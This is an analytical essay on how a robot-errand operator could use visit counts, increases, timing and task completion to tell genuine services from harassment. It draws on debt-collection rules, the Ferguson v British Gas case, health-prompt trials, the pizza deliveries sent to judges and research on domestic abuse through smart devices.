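A collector that has exceeded the limits can defend itself by showing that the law required the call, that the call related directly to active litigation over the debt, or that the person had asked for information. It can also show that the call gave the person a chance to avoid an imminent harm outside the collector's control. For example, if a payment fails on Monday and the creditor will charge a late fee after Tuesday, the collector has a good reason to call on Monday, even if it spoke with the person on Friday.

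In the invented building, the limit of seven flags the wrong flat first. The clinic orders two reminders a day, so it passes the limit on the fourth day. The flatmate orders three visits in the first week and five in the second, so on weekly counts he passes it only in the third, with nine. The limit after a conversation would work even worse. If the woman in flat 12 spoke to the robot at her first dose, it would have to stay away for the next 13 doses.

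The researchers' limits do no better if the operator counts every visit.

| Limit | When flat 12 reaches it | When flat 30 reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| More than seven visits in seven days | Day 4 | Week 3 |
| At least five visits over more than two weeks | Early in week 3 | Early in week 3 |
| At least ten visits over at least four weeks | End of week 4 | End of week 4 |

Those researchers, however, were counting unwanted contact. If the operator counts only visits that the recipient refused or had asked not to receive, flat 12 has four and flat 30 has 24. But then most of the difference comes from what the man said, and the count adds little information beyond that.

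The debt rule works better when the robot also considers the reasons for the visits. The clinic can say that each reminder gives the woman a chance to avoid harm from a missed dose, and that the reminder can't wait a week. None of the four defences fits the flatmate. The man's request would count against the flatmate even if he had kept to five visits a week, well within the limit.

So the operator can use the number of visits to decide who has to explain them, then judge from the explanation whether they should continue. An arbitrary limit does much less damage if exceeding it only leads to a question. These questions do take staff time, since a limit of seven visits a week would flag every patient who takes two tablets a day. The operator could reasonably allow 14 a week where a clinic has supplied a prescription.

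The American rule also has a gap that a robot operator shouldn't copy. The limit applies to each debt separately, so a person with three debts could receive 21 calls in a week without the limit being exceeded. If a robot operator set a separate limit for each stated purpose, the flatmate could likewise send more visits by giving more purposes. The CFPB's general ban on harassment partly closes this gap because it covers the combined effect of a collector's conduct. In one CFPB example, a collector makes seven unanswered calls in a week, which is within the limit, but also sends several emails, and the CFPB treats the combination as likely harassment. A robot company that also sends texts for its customers should count texts and visits together.

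### Testing whether the visits increased

The two flats differ more clearly in how their counts change. The clinic orders 14 visits every week, while the flatmate orders 3, 5, 9 and 15 in successive weeks, an increase of about 70% each week. If that continued, the robot would knock about 26 times in the fifth week.

To check whether such an increase could be due to chance, the operator can compare the number of visits before and after a particular date. The man in flat 30 asked for the visits to stop at the end of week 2. There were eight visits in the two weeks before that and 24 in the two weeks after. If the underlying rate never changed and the visits were independent, each of the 32 visits was equally likely to fall in either period, because the periods are equally long.

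The number of ways to choose which k of the 32 visits fall in the later period is C(32, k), out of 2³² equally likely arrangements. The probability that 24 or more fall there is therefore

[C(32, 24) + C(32, 25) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³² = 15,033,173 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0035,

or about 1 in 286. The clinic has 28 visits in each period, and the probability of 28 or more in the later one is about 0.55, which is unremarkable.

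This calculation is more useful than calculating the chance that somebody picked doors at random, because many services run at a steady rate. It shows that the flatmate's rate probably rose, but not why. An operator that ran the test on 1,000 steady services would expect three or four results this extreme by luck.

The analyst also has to choose the dividing date before looking at the counts. Here, it is the date of the man's request. An analyst who tried every possible date and reported the one with the largest difference would be much more likely to find a rise. Four weeks can be divided between days in 27 places, and multiplying 0.0035 by 27 to correct for this gives about 0.09, which is weak evidence. That correction is too strict, because neighbouring dates give nearly the same answer, but it shows how much the choice of date can matter.

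A bigger problem is that the visits may not be independent. Suppose the flatmate had ordered them in batches of four. The man would have heard the same number of knocks, but the flatmate would have made only eight decisions, two in the earlier period and six in the later one. The probability of six or more of the eight falling in the later period by chance is 37/256, or about 0.14.

In the invented example, each visit has its own order, but a person can place five separate orders in one angry evening. *Mean Birds* (2017), a study of aggression and bullying on Twitter, handles a similar problem by grouping a user's tweets into one session if no gap between them exceeds eight hours. An operator could group orders the same way and run the test on the groups. Eight hours suited those tweets, but a robot company would have to try several values on its own logs. If the allowed gap is too long,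 separate bursts merge into one session. The longest session in the Twitter study contained about 2,600 tweets.

The test is also slow. When the man objected, the robot had visited three times in the first week and five in the second. If the visit rate were constant, the probability of five or more of the eight visits falling in the second week would be about 0.36. A week later, nine of the 17 visits had come after his request, in a third of the total time, and the probability of at least that many was still about 0.08. The evidence does not look strong until the end of week 4, when the robot has ignored his request 24 times. An operator that waited for statistics before acting on "do not come again" would be using them as an excuse to ignore him.

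### Increases with innocent causes

Suppose the woman in flat 12 had become more ill and the clinic had doubled her reminders from 14 to 28 a week for the last two weeks. She would have had 28 visits in the earlier period and 56 in the later one, for which the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.0015, less than half the flatmate's. The whole increase would come from one decision by a doctor, which is another reason to count decisions where the log makes that possible.

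Deadlines can also make visits more frequent. A letting agent may send the robot once a week about an unsigned lease, then every day in the last week before the deadline. These visits should stop once the deadline passes, so the operator can check this explanation by waiting a few days. Missed deliveries are harder to judge because the robot knocks more often when the recipient is out. If software makes three attempts to deliver each parcel, a man who is away for a fortnight can seem to be harassed by a shop he ordered from. Counting parcels as well as knocks would solve this problem, unless he is at home and avoiding the sender.

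In all these cases something changed before the visits increased. The operator should therefore record the reason for any increase and when it arose, preferably as reported by someone other than the requester. A new prescription from the day before the increase is good evidence. A flatmate saying he is more worried is much weaker evidence, particularly if the only recent event is that the man told the flatmate, through the robot, to leave him alone.

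The test also misses campaigns that never speed up. Most of the Bank of Scotland's calls to its customer came in the first half of 2008, so they became less frequent over the whole period, but the court still found harassment. A requester who knows that the company checks for increases could pass the test by starting at a high rate.

### Bunched contact and online bullying

Research on detecting social media bullying has studied timing more than robotics research has. Even so, most detection systems judge one post at a time, according to the survey *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), although bullying usually grows out of sustained conflict. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of early work on detection. Safety tests that give a robot a single order with no history have much the same weakness.

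Some studies have measured how closely comments follow one another. *Detection of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network* (2015) examined Instagram sessions, each a post with its comments, that people had labelled as bullying or not. The more comments in a session arrived within an hour of each other, the more strongly the labellers tended to support calling it bullying, with a correlation of about 0.4. The correlation was much weaker when the researchers allowed longer gaps. In *Prediction of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network* (2015), about 40% of comments in bullying sessions arrived less than an hour after the previous one, compared with 30% in other sessions.

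The difference between 40% and 30% is real but small, and a robot operator that acted on it alone would wrongly suspect many people. The correlation may also be partly circular, because the labellers used a definition of bullying that included repetition over time. Comments under one post can also come from many people, so a quick succession of them may be more like fifty strangers ordering taxis to the same street than one person repeatedly harassing someone.

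Later systems combine timing with content. TGBully, from *Improving Cyberbully Detection with User Interaction* (2020), models how users interact, using the similarity of comments and the intervals between them. *Unsupervised Cyberbullying Detection via Time-Informed Gaussian Mixture Model* (2020) describes a system that learns without labelled examples. It jointly estimates the likelihood of bullying and models when comments arrive, and the paper reports that combining the two tasks improved performance on two real datasets.

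An errand robot offers much less content to combine, because it uses the same polite sentence on every visit to flat 30. The intervals between visits are still worth computing, as the debt rule's crowded Friday suggests. An operator can record the shortest interval and the largest number of visits in any one day. Fifteen visits in a week could mean about two a day or all 15 on Sunday, and the weekly total doesn't distinguish between them.

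### Whether escalation predicts harm

There is little evidence that increasingly frequent visits lead to something worse, partly because researchers use "escalation" to mean different things. *Approach and escalation in stalking* (2012), which examined 211 cases from a specialist clinic, defines it as going from communicating with a victim to approaching them in person. Among stalkers who weren't former partners, this step was linked with psychosis and with seeking an intimate relationship. By that definition, going from ten letters a week to 50 isn't escalation. The distinction between communicating and approaching is hard to apply to a robot, which physically approaches the victim while the requester stays at home.

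Weekes and Storey (2025), in the encyclopedia chapter *Stalking*, report that stalkers with psychopathy, a personality disorder, increase the frequency, severity and variety of what they do. This doesn't show that a person whose visits increase is likely to cause serious harm, and a robot company can't diagnose anyone from an order log.

Predicting violence is difficult even for clinicians with far more information, as *Violence in stalking situations* (2009) acknowledges. The better-established warning signs are threats and a former intimate relationship. Weekes and Storey cite a study of self-identified victims in which 45% of those stalked by a former partner had been physically assaulted, compared with 14% of the others. They also describe SASH, a screening tool that police and other first responders can complete from observable facts. Cases it rated as low concern involved less severe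 stalking six months later. However, its 16 items also cover the perpetrator's history and the victim's situation, so this result doesn't show that an increase in contact is a useful warning by itself.

The duration of the visits is a better-supported sign of harm short of injury than an increase in their frequency. Mullen and colleagues observe that the potential damage to the victim grows with the length of the stalking, and that the degree of fear and intimidation matters whether or not an assault happens. A knock every evening for six months may well do more damage than a week of very frequent visits that then stop. An operator that wants to limit distress should therefore review long series of visits periodically, even if their rate never changes, starting with those where nobody has confirmed a reason for the visits.

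If the flatmate had sent the robot once a day from the start, he would never have exceeded seven visits a week, and no test would have found an increase. The daughter who sends it to her father every morning would produce the same counts. In the log, the two cases might then differ only in what the men said at the door and when the robot knocked.

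## Checking whether the schedule is fixed or follows the person

The clinic's reminders come at the same two times every day, whatever the woman in flat 12 is doing. The former flatmate's visits tend to come just after the man in flat 30 gets home. A fixed timetable may suggest service, and one that follows the person may suggest harassment, but these two cases don't establish a rule.

But visits on a fixed schedule can still wear someone down, and many good services watch what a person is doing to choose a better moment. Sometimes the two kinds of schedule can't be told apart. If a man gets home at six every evening, a daily visit fixed for five past six also follows his arrival.

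### Bills that kept coming

Lisa Ferguson, a property investor, moved her gas supply from British Gas to npower on 25 May 2006. Her account of the billing that followed is annexed to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009). In August, British Gas billed her £236.40 for a period that ended seven weeks after she left. She returned the reminder with a note that the account was closed, and British Gas then threatened to cut off her gas. In October, she paid a bill of £158.23 for the time before she left, and British Gas confirmed that she had paid in full. In November, it billed her £253.31 for the months after she had left.

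By January, the letters contradicted one another. In a letter dated 2 January, the company's head of debt threatened legal action, disconnection and a report to a credit reference agency within ten days. A letter dated 5 January confirmed that she had left in May and asked her to ignore an earlier reminder. British Gas apologised on 9 January, then issued another bill for £253.31 on 18 January. By then she had complained to the energy watchdog, and her solicitor had written to the company. She later wrote twice to the chairman, who did not reply.

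The dates suggest a fixed program. After each bill, in August and November, a reminder followed exactly 21 days later and a threat of disconnection 14 days after that. The second threat was dated Christmas Day, five days after she had sent the bill back. Under the tempting rule, this regular timing would count in the company's favour.

Ferguson sued for harassment, claiming £5,000 for distress and £5,000 for lost time and expenses. British Gas asked the courts to strike out her claim without a trial. It argued that its conduct wasn't serious enough, that she knew the demands were unjustified, and that she should have taken computer-generated letters less seriously than letters from a person. It also argued that she had to identify either a senior person who directed the conduct or an employee who was responsible for it.

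The Court of Appeal refused to strike out the claim. Lord Justice Jacob accepted that harassment must be grave, because everyone has to put up with some annoyance, but he thought it strongly arguable that this conduct was grave enough. He rejected the argument based on automation because "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer", and because a real person had to read the letters. He wrote that the system must at times have seemed to the claimant like "a monster machine out of control moving relentlessly forward". Knowing that a computer had sent a threat would not reassure her much, since the same computer might carry it out.

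The court was deciding only whether to strike out her claim, so it assumed she would prove everything she alleged. It made no final finding that British Gas had harassed her. British Gas later settled for an undisclosed sum, according to OUT-LAW News' *Debt collection can be harassment*, so no trial tested her account.

The judges' views on what a company must know were also provisional. Jacob doubted that a company could excuse itself by showing that one part of it didn't know what another part was doing. In his view, the Act's reasonable person would know both what the company had sent and what the victim had replied. Nearly Legal's *The Gas Man Cometh* (2009) points out that, on this approach, what any individual at British Gas knew would be irrelevant. Lord Justice Lloyd thought the answer was more likely to depend on whether the Act treats everything done in the course of a company's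 business as the company's own conduct.

An errand company could easily build a similar system. Suppose the clinic's software places two orders a day and never reads what the woman says at the door. She could tell the robot every morning that she had finished her course of tablets, and it would still return every evening.

British Gas's system may have responded to payment, though. Ferguson's claim records no further demand for nearly six weeks after she paid the October bill. A schedule can therefore respond to payment but not to complaints, so an operator needs to check what, if anything, the schedule responds to.

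### Health prompts that choose their moment

A *just-in-time adaptive intervention* is a program that uses recent information about a person to decide what support to offer and when. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that it uses decision rules to adjust the support to things like the weather or the person's heart rate. Under one such rule, the program might suggest a walk if someone has been sitting for an hour and it isn't raining.

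HeartSteps, one of the best-known examples, combines a phone app with a wrist tracker to encourage inactive adults to walk. In its first trial, the app could send up to five suggestions a day at times the users had chosen. If the tracker showed someone already walking, the app sent nothing, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. The app probably tracked its users' movements more closely than the flatmate could track those of the man in flat 30, but it used the tracking partly to hold suggestions back.

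In a later version, the rules also depend on how often the system has already interrupted someone. *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)* describes rules based on whether the person needs a prompt, has an opportunity to walk and is likely to be receptive. One condition for being considered receptive is having received fewer than six notifications.

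Researchers test these prompts with *micro-randomised trials*. Each time the app could send a prompt, it decides at random whether to do so. The researchers then compare what people do in the next half-hour or hour with and without a prompt. Since the decision is random, the app can't appear to work merely because it picked moments when people were about to walk anyway. Each person is randomised many times, so the researchers can also see whether the response weakens over the weeks, which may be a sign of fatigue.

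Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, ran such a trial for six months with people who had high blood pressure. Four times a day, the app had a 25% chance of sending a prompt about walking or salt. The analysis covered 287 people and 187,517 decision points. In the hour after a walking prompt, people took about 1% more steps than without one. The 95% confidence interval ranged from 2% fewer to 4% more, so the trial found no clear effect.

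The salt prompts didn't increase the number of lower-salt choices people recorded over the next day either, but they nearly doubled the chance that someone would open the app within an hour. This effect faded over the six months but never disappeared. Golbus and colleagues suggest that people may have learned what they needed or may have got used to the prompts. An operator would face the same ambiguity if the woman in flat 12 gradually stopped answering the door, because she might be tired of the robot or might now remember her tablets without it.

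Studies don't always find fatigue. Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023), in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, randomised an 8 pm message to 350 users of Drink Less, an app for cutting down on alcohol. The message made them 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour, and this effect didn't change significantly over 30 days. However, the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,200 users to test for such a change, so the trial could easily have missed a gradual decline.

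Adapting to the person may not improve a service much. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies. Four of seven micro-randomised trials reported a short-term increase in activity, but the review found it unclear whether adaptive programs were better than simpler, non-adaptive ones. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a requester who wants flexible timing has a good medical reason.

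The people in these trials also had some control over the timing. Golbus and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part and had chosen the times of day for their prompts, and they could ask to change those times. Drink Less users could turn notifications off in their phone settings. But at flat 30, the flatmate chooses the times, and the man's only attempt to change them had no effect.

### Whether contact falls, stays the same or rises

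The robot can learn more from what happens to the timetable when the person refuses, avoids the visits or moves away than from whether the timetable is fixed. Contact can fall, stay the same or rise.

| Case | What the person does | What happens to contact | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walking app | Starts walking without a prompt | Falls, because the app sends nothing | Service |
| The clinic's reminders | Turns one away | Stays the same, because the next dose is due | Service, while the prescription lasts |
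| British Gas's bills | Writes that she is no longer a customer | Continues on the same timetable | A purpose that has lapsed, with or without malice |
| The flatmate's visits | Asks for them to end | Rises | Persecution, unless something else explains the rise |
| A daughter checking on her father | Stops answering the door | Rises until somebody has seen him | Service, if it then falls again |
| A former partner's visits | Moves without giving a new address | Stays the same, at the new door | Pursuit, unless there is a legal reason to find the person |

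The operator can measure whether contact rose or fell by counting the visits in equal periods before and after the event and dividing the later count by the earlier one. A result below 1 means contact fell. Flat 30 had 8 visits before the man's request and 24 after it, so the result is 3. Flat 12 gets the same number of visits every week, so the result after each refusal is 1.

That value of 1 is hard to interpret, because the Bank of Scotland's calls could also have produced it if they had continued at the same rate after the customer objected. To interpret it, the operator has to know what the person turned down. The woman in flat 12 declined individual reminders, whereas Ferguson disputed the reason for every later bill when she wrote that her account was closed.

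After a move, a result of 1 is more worrying. A program that has only an address will keep sending the robot to the old door, so visits to the person who moved should fall to zero. If they continue at the new door, somebody must have learned the new address. The person may have given it to the clinic, so the operator should check who supplied it.

A fall in contact after a complaint can also mislead. People tend to complain after a week with unusually many visits, and the next week will often have fewer by chance. The operator shouldn't give a requester much credit for going from nine visits to seven, especially if the person who complained asked for the visits to stop.

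### Testing the timing at flat 30

The man in flat 30 returns home once a day. In the last two weeks, 18 of the 24 visits came within 15 minutes after he got in. The robot works from 07:00 to 23:00, which is 960 minutes, so if the visits were spread evenly over the day and had nothing to do with his movements, the expected number in that window would be

24 × 15 / 960 = 0.375, or about 0.4.

The actual number, 18, is 48 times that, but the calculation assumes that visits are spread evenly over 16 hours, and few people order them that way. The flatmate may have a job and place his orders in the evening, when the man also comes home. Suppose all 24 visits fell between 17:00 and 20:00, and the man always came home early enough in those three hours for the whole window to fit. Using 180 minutes instead of 960 gives an expected two visits. If the visits and the man's return always fell within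 the same hour, the expected number would be six. Eighteen is still well above either figure, so evening timing alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

A shared routine could also explain the match, though. If the man gets home at six every day and the flatmate orders a visit whenever he finishes work at six, the two times will match without anyone watching. To check this, the operator can compare each day's visits with the man's return on a different day. If the matches remain, the visits could just come at a regular hour. If most of them disappear, the visits were following his actual return. Days when he was unusually late are especially useful, because a visit at ten past nine on the one evening he came home at nine is hard to explain by habit.

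The operator should count the returns on which the robot appeared as well as the visits. He came home 14 times in those two weeks, so the 18 visits can't each match a different return. If the robot met him on 12 of the 14 evenings, someone probably knew his movements well. Six visits on each of three evenings would also total 18, but would be much weaker evidence of following, because someone could have guessed his return time on those evenings and kept sending the robot back.

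The order times in the log can show how the flatmate knows when to send the robot. An order placed at noon for delivery at six suggests that the flatmate knows the man's routine. An order placed two minutes after he came in unusually late suggests that the flatmate may have some way of seeing him. The operator should treat the second case as more urgent.

The test also needs the man's return times, which the robot has no good reason to collect. It is better to run the test only after a complaint, using times he chooses to supply from his notes or phone, and to delete them afterwards unless he wants them kept as evidence. The operator therefore can't use the test to find victims who haven't complained.

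For visits that aren't urgent, the operator could pick a random time within an agreed period of several hours, as in the health trials. The flatmate could then no longer time the robot's arrival for when the man gets home. This would prevent following instead of detecting it, but it wouldn't make the visits welcome.

### A courier who needs a signature

An honest courier can produce the same timing as the flatmate. Suppose a shop sends the man five parcels in a fortnight, each of which he has to sign for. The courier's software has learned from failed deliveries of earlier orders that he is out until the evening, so it sends the robot soon after he usually gets home. All five visits come within 15 minutes of his return, compared with 75% for the flatmate, so a rule based only on timing would flag the courier first.

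The courier may also come more often when the man avoids contact. If he doesn't open the door, the robot has to come back, perhaps twice the next day. Neither the timing of the visits nor whether they increase when he avoids them is enough to tell the courier from someone pursuing him.

The operator can tell service from harassment by checking whether the visits stop once the task is done. It should record in advance what would complete the task, then count any visits made for that task afterward. The courier's task is complete when the man signs for the parcel, so there should be no visits for it after that. If he refuses the parcel, the courier should return it to the shop and stop visiting.

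The flatmate had ordered the robot to "ask if he needs anything". The man had answered by the end of the second week at the latest, when he told the robot "do not come again", but it came another 24 times. He had turned down the whole offer, even if his needs changed from day to day, as the flatmate could argue.

This check will wrongly flag some careless but harmless services. If a courier's database fails to record a signature, the robot may return the next evening for a parcel the man has already opened. British Gas would have failed the check too, because it sent new demands after confirming that Ferguson had paid in full. A failure therefore shows that the visits have continued after their purpose was met, which is a good reason to stop them even when nobody meant any harm. For repeated services, the operator has to define when each visit is complete and when the whole series is complete.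 For example, one reminder ends when the woman takes her tablet, and the series ends with the prescription.

The check will miss a requester who keeps creating new tasks, like the man who returns his former wife's shoes one at a time. If the flatmate sent a small parcel every evening and required a signature for each, the robot would have a reason to arrive just after the recipient got home, and each delivery would end properly when he signed.

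## What the robot cannot see and what can be faked

If the man in flat 30 signed for a small parcel every evening, the log would look much the same whether a shop or the former flatmate sent the parcels. The log doesn't record what the sender wants or how the man feels when he signs. His politeness wouldn't reveal his feelings either, because a frightened person can be as polite to a robot as a contented one.

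The robot also can't see the history between the two men, because an order form has no field for earlier threats or relationships. An ordinary object, or a name on a label, can mean something to the recipient that nobody else would notice.

Staff can learn some of this by asking the recipient, who can often explain the history and the meaning in a sentence or two.

### Pizzas in a murdered man's name

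In July 2020, a lawyer with a grievance posed as a deliveryman and came to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge. He shot and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. A few years later, pizzas that nobody in the house had ordered began arriving at other judges' homes, some sent in Daniel Anderl's name.

John McConnell, a federal judge in Rhode Island, received a pizza ordered in Anderl's name in 2025. Rogin and Anderson reported for PBS in August 2026 that he was deeply disturbed when he noticed the name. Robert Lasnik, a judge in Washington State, received pizzas under the same name after a television station picked up an article in which he criticised attacks on judges. His two adult children, who live in different cities, received them too. Lasnik took the deliveries to mean "we know where you live, we know where your kids live", and that they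 could die as Anderl had (Riccardi, 2025, *Judges who rule against Trump are getting ‘pizza doxings’*).

Published counts differ, partly because they cover different things. Salas told Riccardi that the US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, had informed her of more than 100 cases since 2024, most of them in 2025. Durbin (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the attorney general and the FBI's director on 10 June, citing press reports of more than 100 deliveries under review. He put the number of deliveries in Anderl's name at 20 or more, in seven states and Washington, D.C. Salas put that number at about two dozen in CBS News' *Federal judges targeted nationwide by "pizza doxxings"*.

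IBTimes UK counts judges instead of deliveries and puts the number at more than 50. Straight Arrow News' *From pizza intimidation to murder attempts, American judges are under attack* reports a total of about two dozen deliveries to judges and their families from March to May 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the Marshals' figure. The true total is probably higher than any of these. Salas has heard of cases involving state judges from Colorado to Florida. The Marshals don't protect state judges, and very few states track threats to judges.

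Nobody has said publicly whether the senders are one person, a group or a series of imitators. Salas calls the deliveries a coordinated attack. In an earlier letter, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published on 6 May, Durbin asked how many suspects the authorities had identified and whether they had reason to suspect coordination. Five weeks later, he had received no reply. In March 2026, Gadyaces Serralta, the director of the Marshals Service, told The Washington Times (2026) that his agency had an "open investigation", with help from the FBI and the CIA, and that he was very satisfied with its progress. The newspaper reported no arrests. CBS News' *White House says it's "deeply unserious" to suggest Trump comments on judges*, from the same month, also describes the Marshals as still investigating.

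Each courier presumably saw one normal order. The markers would not have helped him, because a single delivery isn't frequent, a first delivery can't follow a refusal, and most pizza orders go to one address. The deliveries barely counted as repetition from his side, since they were spread over judges in many cities. Someone could recognize the pattern only by comparing the orders, knowing that the recipients were judges or their relatives, and remembering who Daniel Anderl was.

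Once the press had reported the name, a delivery company could have held every order that used it and phoned the household first. This would have taken little effort, since few genuine customers share the name. But the senders could have switched to another name, and the check would have come too late to help the first judges.

A company could let recipients register senders or objects to block. This would work for a woman whose former partner always sent lilies after hitting her. But a list of what frightens each customer would be useful to anyone who wanted to frighten them, so she might prefer to register only his name.

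The deliveries may also have had a practical use. Security analysts have warned, according to CBS News, that a hoax delivery can bring an official to the door and confirm an address for a later attack. An errand robot can also confirm an address, without anybody noticing, if it tells the requester that somebody answered. The operator should not tell a private requester whether anyone was at home unless the recipient agrees. The flatmate doesn't need to know when the man in flat 30 is in, although a shop needs proof of delivery and a clinic needs to know about a missed dose.

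### Believing in a campaign that does not exist

People can also see a threat in unrelated events. *Complaints of group-stalking ('gang-stalking')* (2015), by Lorraine Sheridan and David James, used responses to an anonymous online questionnaire about being stalked. It compared 128 people who said a group was stalking them with 128 who described a single stalker. The researchers judged all 128 group complaints likely to be delusional, along with five (3.9%) of the others.

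Those who complained of harassment by groups also had more symptoms of depression and trauma, and more trouble at work and in their social lives, so they were suffering even if no group was harassing them.

The researchers had only written answers, so they judged each account by its plausibility, and true accounts can sound implausible. If a judge had said in early 2025 that strangers around the country were sending pizzas in the name of a colleague's murdered son, a sceptical listener might have suspected a delusion. An operator still has reason to believe most people who complain to it, because a typical complaint will concern one requester, and in the study 123 of the 128 accounts of a single stalker did not look delusional.

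Real victims can also be hard to believe when their abuser uses technology. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding, 2020), a review of research on intimate partner violence, lists gaslighting (making someone doubt her own memory or perception) among the things abusers do with smart devices. A woman who tells the police that her lights go off by themselves and the robot keeps coming into her room may be describing exactly what her husband does from his phone.

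A visit log can help staff check whether the events happened and who ordered them. Suppose a robot passes a woman's window every 20 minutes on its way to other customers. If she looks out ten times a day for two minutes each time, she will see it about once a day. She would be right that it comes every day, and could easily conclude that it comes for her. Staff could check the log for a week when she was away. If the robot passed just as often that week, it wasn't following her.

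Staff should then tell her what they found, such as which orders took the robot down her street, and leave any diagnosis to doctors. They might move the route for a while if that is easy. A log that shows no harassment rules out only that company's robots, and only if the log is complete. Staff should keep checking even if a person's earlier complaints were mistaken, since someone with delusions can also have a former partner who harasses her.

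### Who could falsify each marker

Someone can use false signals to make harassment look like service, or service look like harassment. For example, someone could tell the robot to stop coming to flat 12, so that the woman there loses her medication reminders. The difficulty ratings below are rough judgements.

| Marker | False signal, and who could supply it | Difficulty | Counter-check |
|---|---|---|---|
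| Benefit | The requester gives a false purpose | Very easy on a form, harder if a professional has to confirm it | Contact the professional through details that staff have looked up themselves |
| Benefit | Another person orders in the recipient's name | Easy for anyone who knows the name and address | Confirm with the recipient before the first visit |
| Withdrawal of consent | Another person at the door, or with the password, ends a useful service | Easy for a housemate, harder for a stranger | Pause the visits and speak to the recipient alone |
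| Withdrawal of consent | Another person reports that the recipient has changed his mind | Easy for someone who controls his phone | Accept renewed consent only by a route he chose when he withdrew |
| Singling out | The requester sends needless visits to other people as cover | Easy, but each visit costs money | Compare only people to whom the stated reason applies |
| Frequency | The requester divides the visits between accounts, helpers or companies | Moderate | Count all visits to the door as well as each requester's |
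| Increase | The requester keeps the rate constant | Very easy | Review long series even if the rate never changes |
| Timing | The requester varies the times, or blames the software | Easy, but he gives up some control | Record who set the schedule |
| Any of them | Another person uses an innocent man's account to make him look like a harasser | Needs his password or his unlocked phone | Ask him about the orders before accusing him |

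If staff try to confirm a stated purpose by ringing a clinic to ask whether the woman in flat 12 is a patient there, the clinic should refuse to answer, since the caller could be anybody. A better way is for the clinic to place the order itself, with an end date, or for the patient to authorise the clinic to confirm such an order. Staff then only need to ask whether the clinic wants 14 visits a week until that date, and don't have to learn what the tablets are for. Confirmation makes lying harder, but it doesn't show why somebody wants the visits.

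The robot can't reliably tell who has opened the door, so a request to stop or restart visits may be false. The operator should generally check the speaker's identity before restarting visits, but not before stopping them. If an unknown speaker at flat 30 says "do not come again", the operator loses almost nothing by obeying, even if the speaker is a visitor playing a joke. But obeying the same person's claim that "he would like you to come back" could restart the harassment.

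If the robot obeys at flat 12, the woman could miss several doses. It should still leave, but the clinic should hear about it the same day so that a nurse can speak to her. The nurse needs to reach her alone, because someone who ended the reminders in her name might also answer her phone. Two people who share a flat may also disagree about the robot. Both instructions are then genuine, and the log should record who gave each one.

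### Dividing the visits

The man in flat 30 received 24 visits in the last two weeks. If six robots with separate logs had split them equally, each would have knocked twice a week, about as often as a grocery delivery and well below a limit of seven visits in seven days.

A statistical test wouldn't help, because each robot would have only four visits to analyse. If the rate were constant, the probability that all four fell in the second of the two weeks would be (1/2)⁴, or about 0.06. So even the most extreme result from a single log couldn't meet the 5% standard that researchers commonly use for evidence of an increase.

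Timing survives the division better, because it depends on a proportion. Of the 24 visits, 18 came within 15 minutes after the man got home, so each robot would have made about three of its four visits in that window. If all visits fell within the same three hours of the evening, each would have a 1 in 12 chance of landing there by accident. The probability of at least three out of four doing so is

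[4 × 11 + 1] / 12⁴ = 45 / 20,736 ≈ 0.002,

or about 1 in 460. If the visits and his return always fell within the same hour, the chance for each visit would be 1 in 4, and the probability would rise to about 0.05. But he would have to complain to each operator separately and supply the times when he came home.

Withdrawing consent is also less effective when the six robots belong to different companies. If one company owns them all, a shared log solves the problem, because the man has to object only once. With six companies, he has to say "do not come again" six times, and he can object to each company only after its first visit. Even if all six obey immediately, he still receives six visits, though not 24. Sharing records between companies could reduce the number further, but it would considerably weaken privacy.

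The flatmate also doesn't need false accounts if his friends believe his story about a neighbour in trouble. Five of them could each send the robot in good faith and answer any question about their purpose honestly. Only the total number of visits to the door would look odd.

### When the abuser is the authorised user

These checks mostly assume that the harasser lives elsewhere and that a company keeps the log. In a home with its own robot, the abuser may own the robot, the account and the log.

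Alshehri and colleagues consider an abuser who logs in with his own password and uses ordinary features to harm his partner, leaving aside hacking and faulty devices. He needs no technical skill, and better passwords won't keep him out. Whoever sets up the device usually holds the owner account, and can use it to add other people, remove their access and control the usage history.

They compare three ways of stalking someone. Following a person in the street takes a lot of effort and exposes the stalker to witnesses and resistance. Using the victim's own phone takes less effort but is still very risky. They rate both effort and risk as low for smart home devices the abuser owns, because he can act at once from anywhere and delete the history. These ratings are based on argument, not measurements of actual abuse, but the point about deletion is hard to dispute.

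Suppose a husband tells the household robot to go to his wife every half hour and ask if she needs anything. The purpose he gives is kind, and if she tells the robot to stop, he can override her or erase her refusal. The robot has nobody else in the home to compare her with, and the timing means little because he already knows where she is. A devoted husband with a sick wife might give the same instruction. An outside operator could at least close the flatmate's account, but here the company would have to take away a customer's own machine based on a log that he can edit.

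In *Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse*, Winkle and Mulvihill (2024) developed a typology of domestic abuse involving robots to help designers assess the risks. As Azeem and colleagues summarize it, an abuser can use a robot as his avatar or tool, to act on his behalf or to watch the victim. The abuse may be physical, psychological or sexual. He can also damage the robot because the victim cherishes it.

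The visits every half hour are an example of the robot being used as a tool. A man who speaks through its loudspeaker while he is at work uses it more as an avatar. Damage to a cherished robot involves no visits. Suppose a lonely woman talks to the robot every day, and her husband threatens to smash it whenever she telephones her sister. A count of knocks would show no trace of this abuse, and every other marker based on repetition would also fail, even if the log were accurate.

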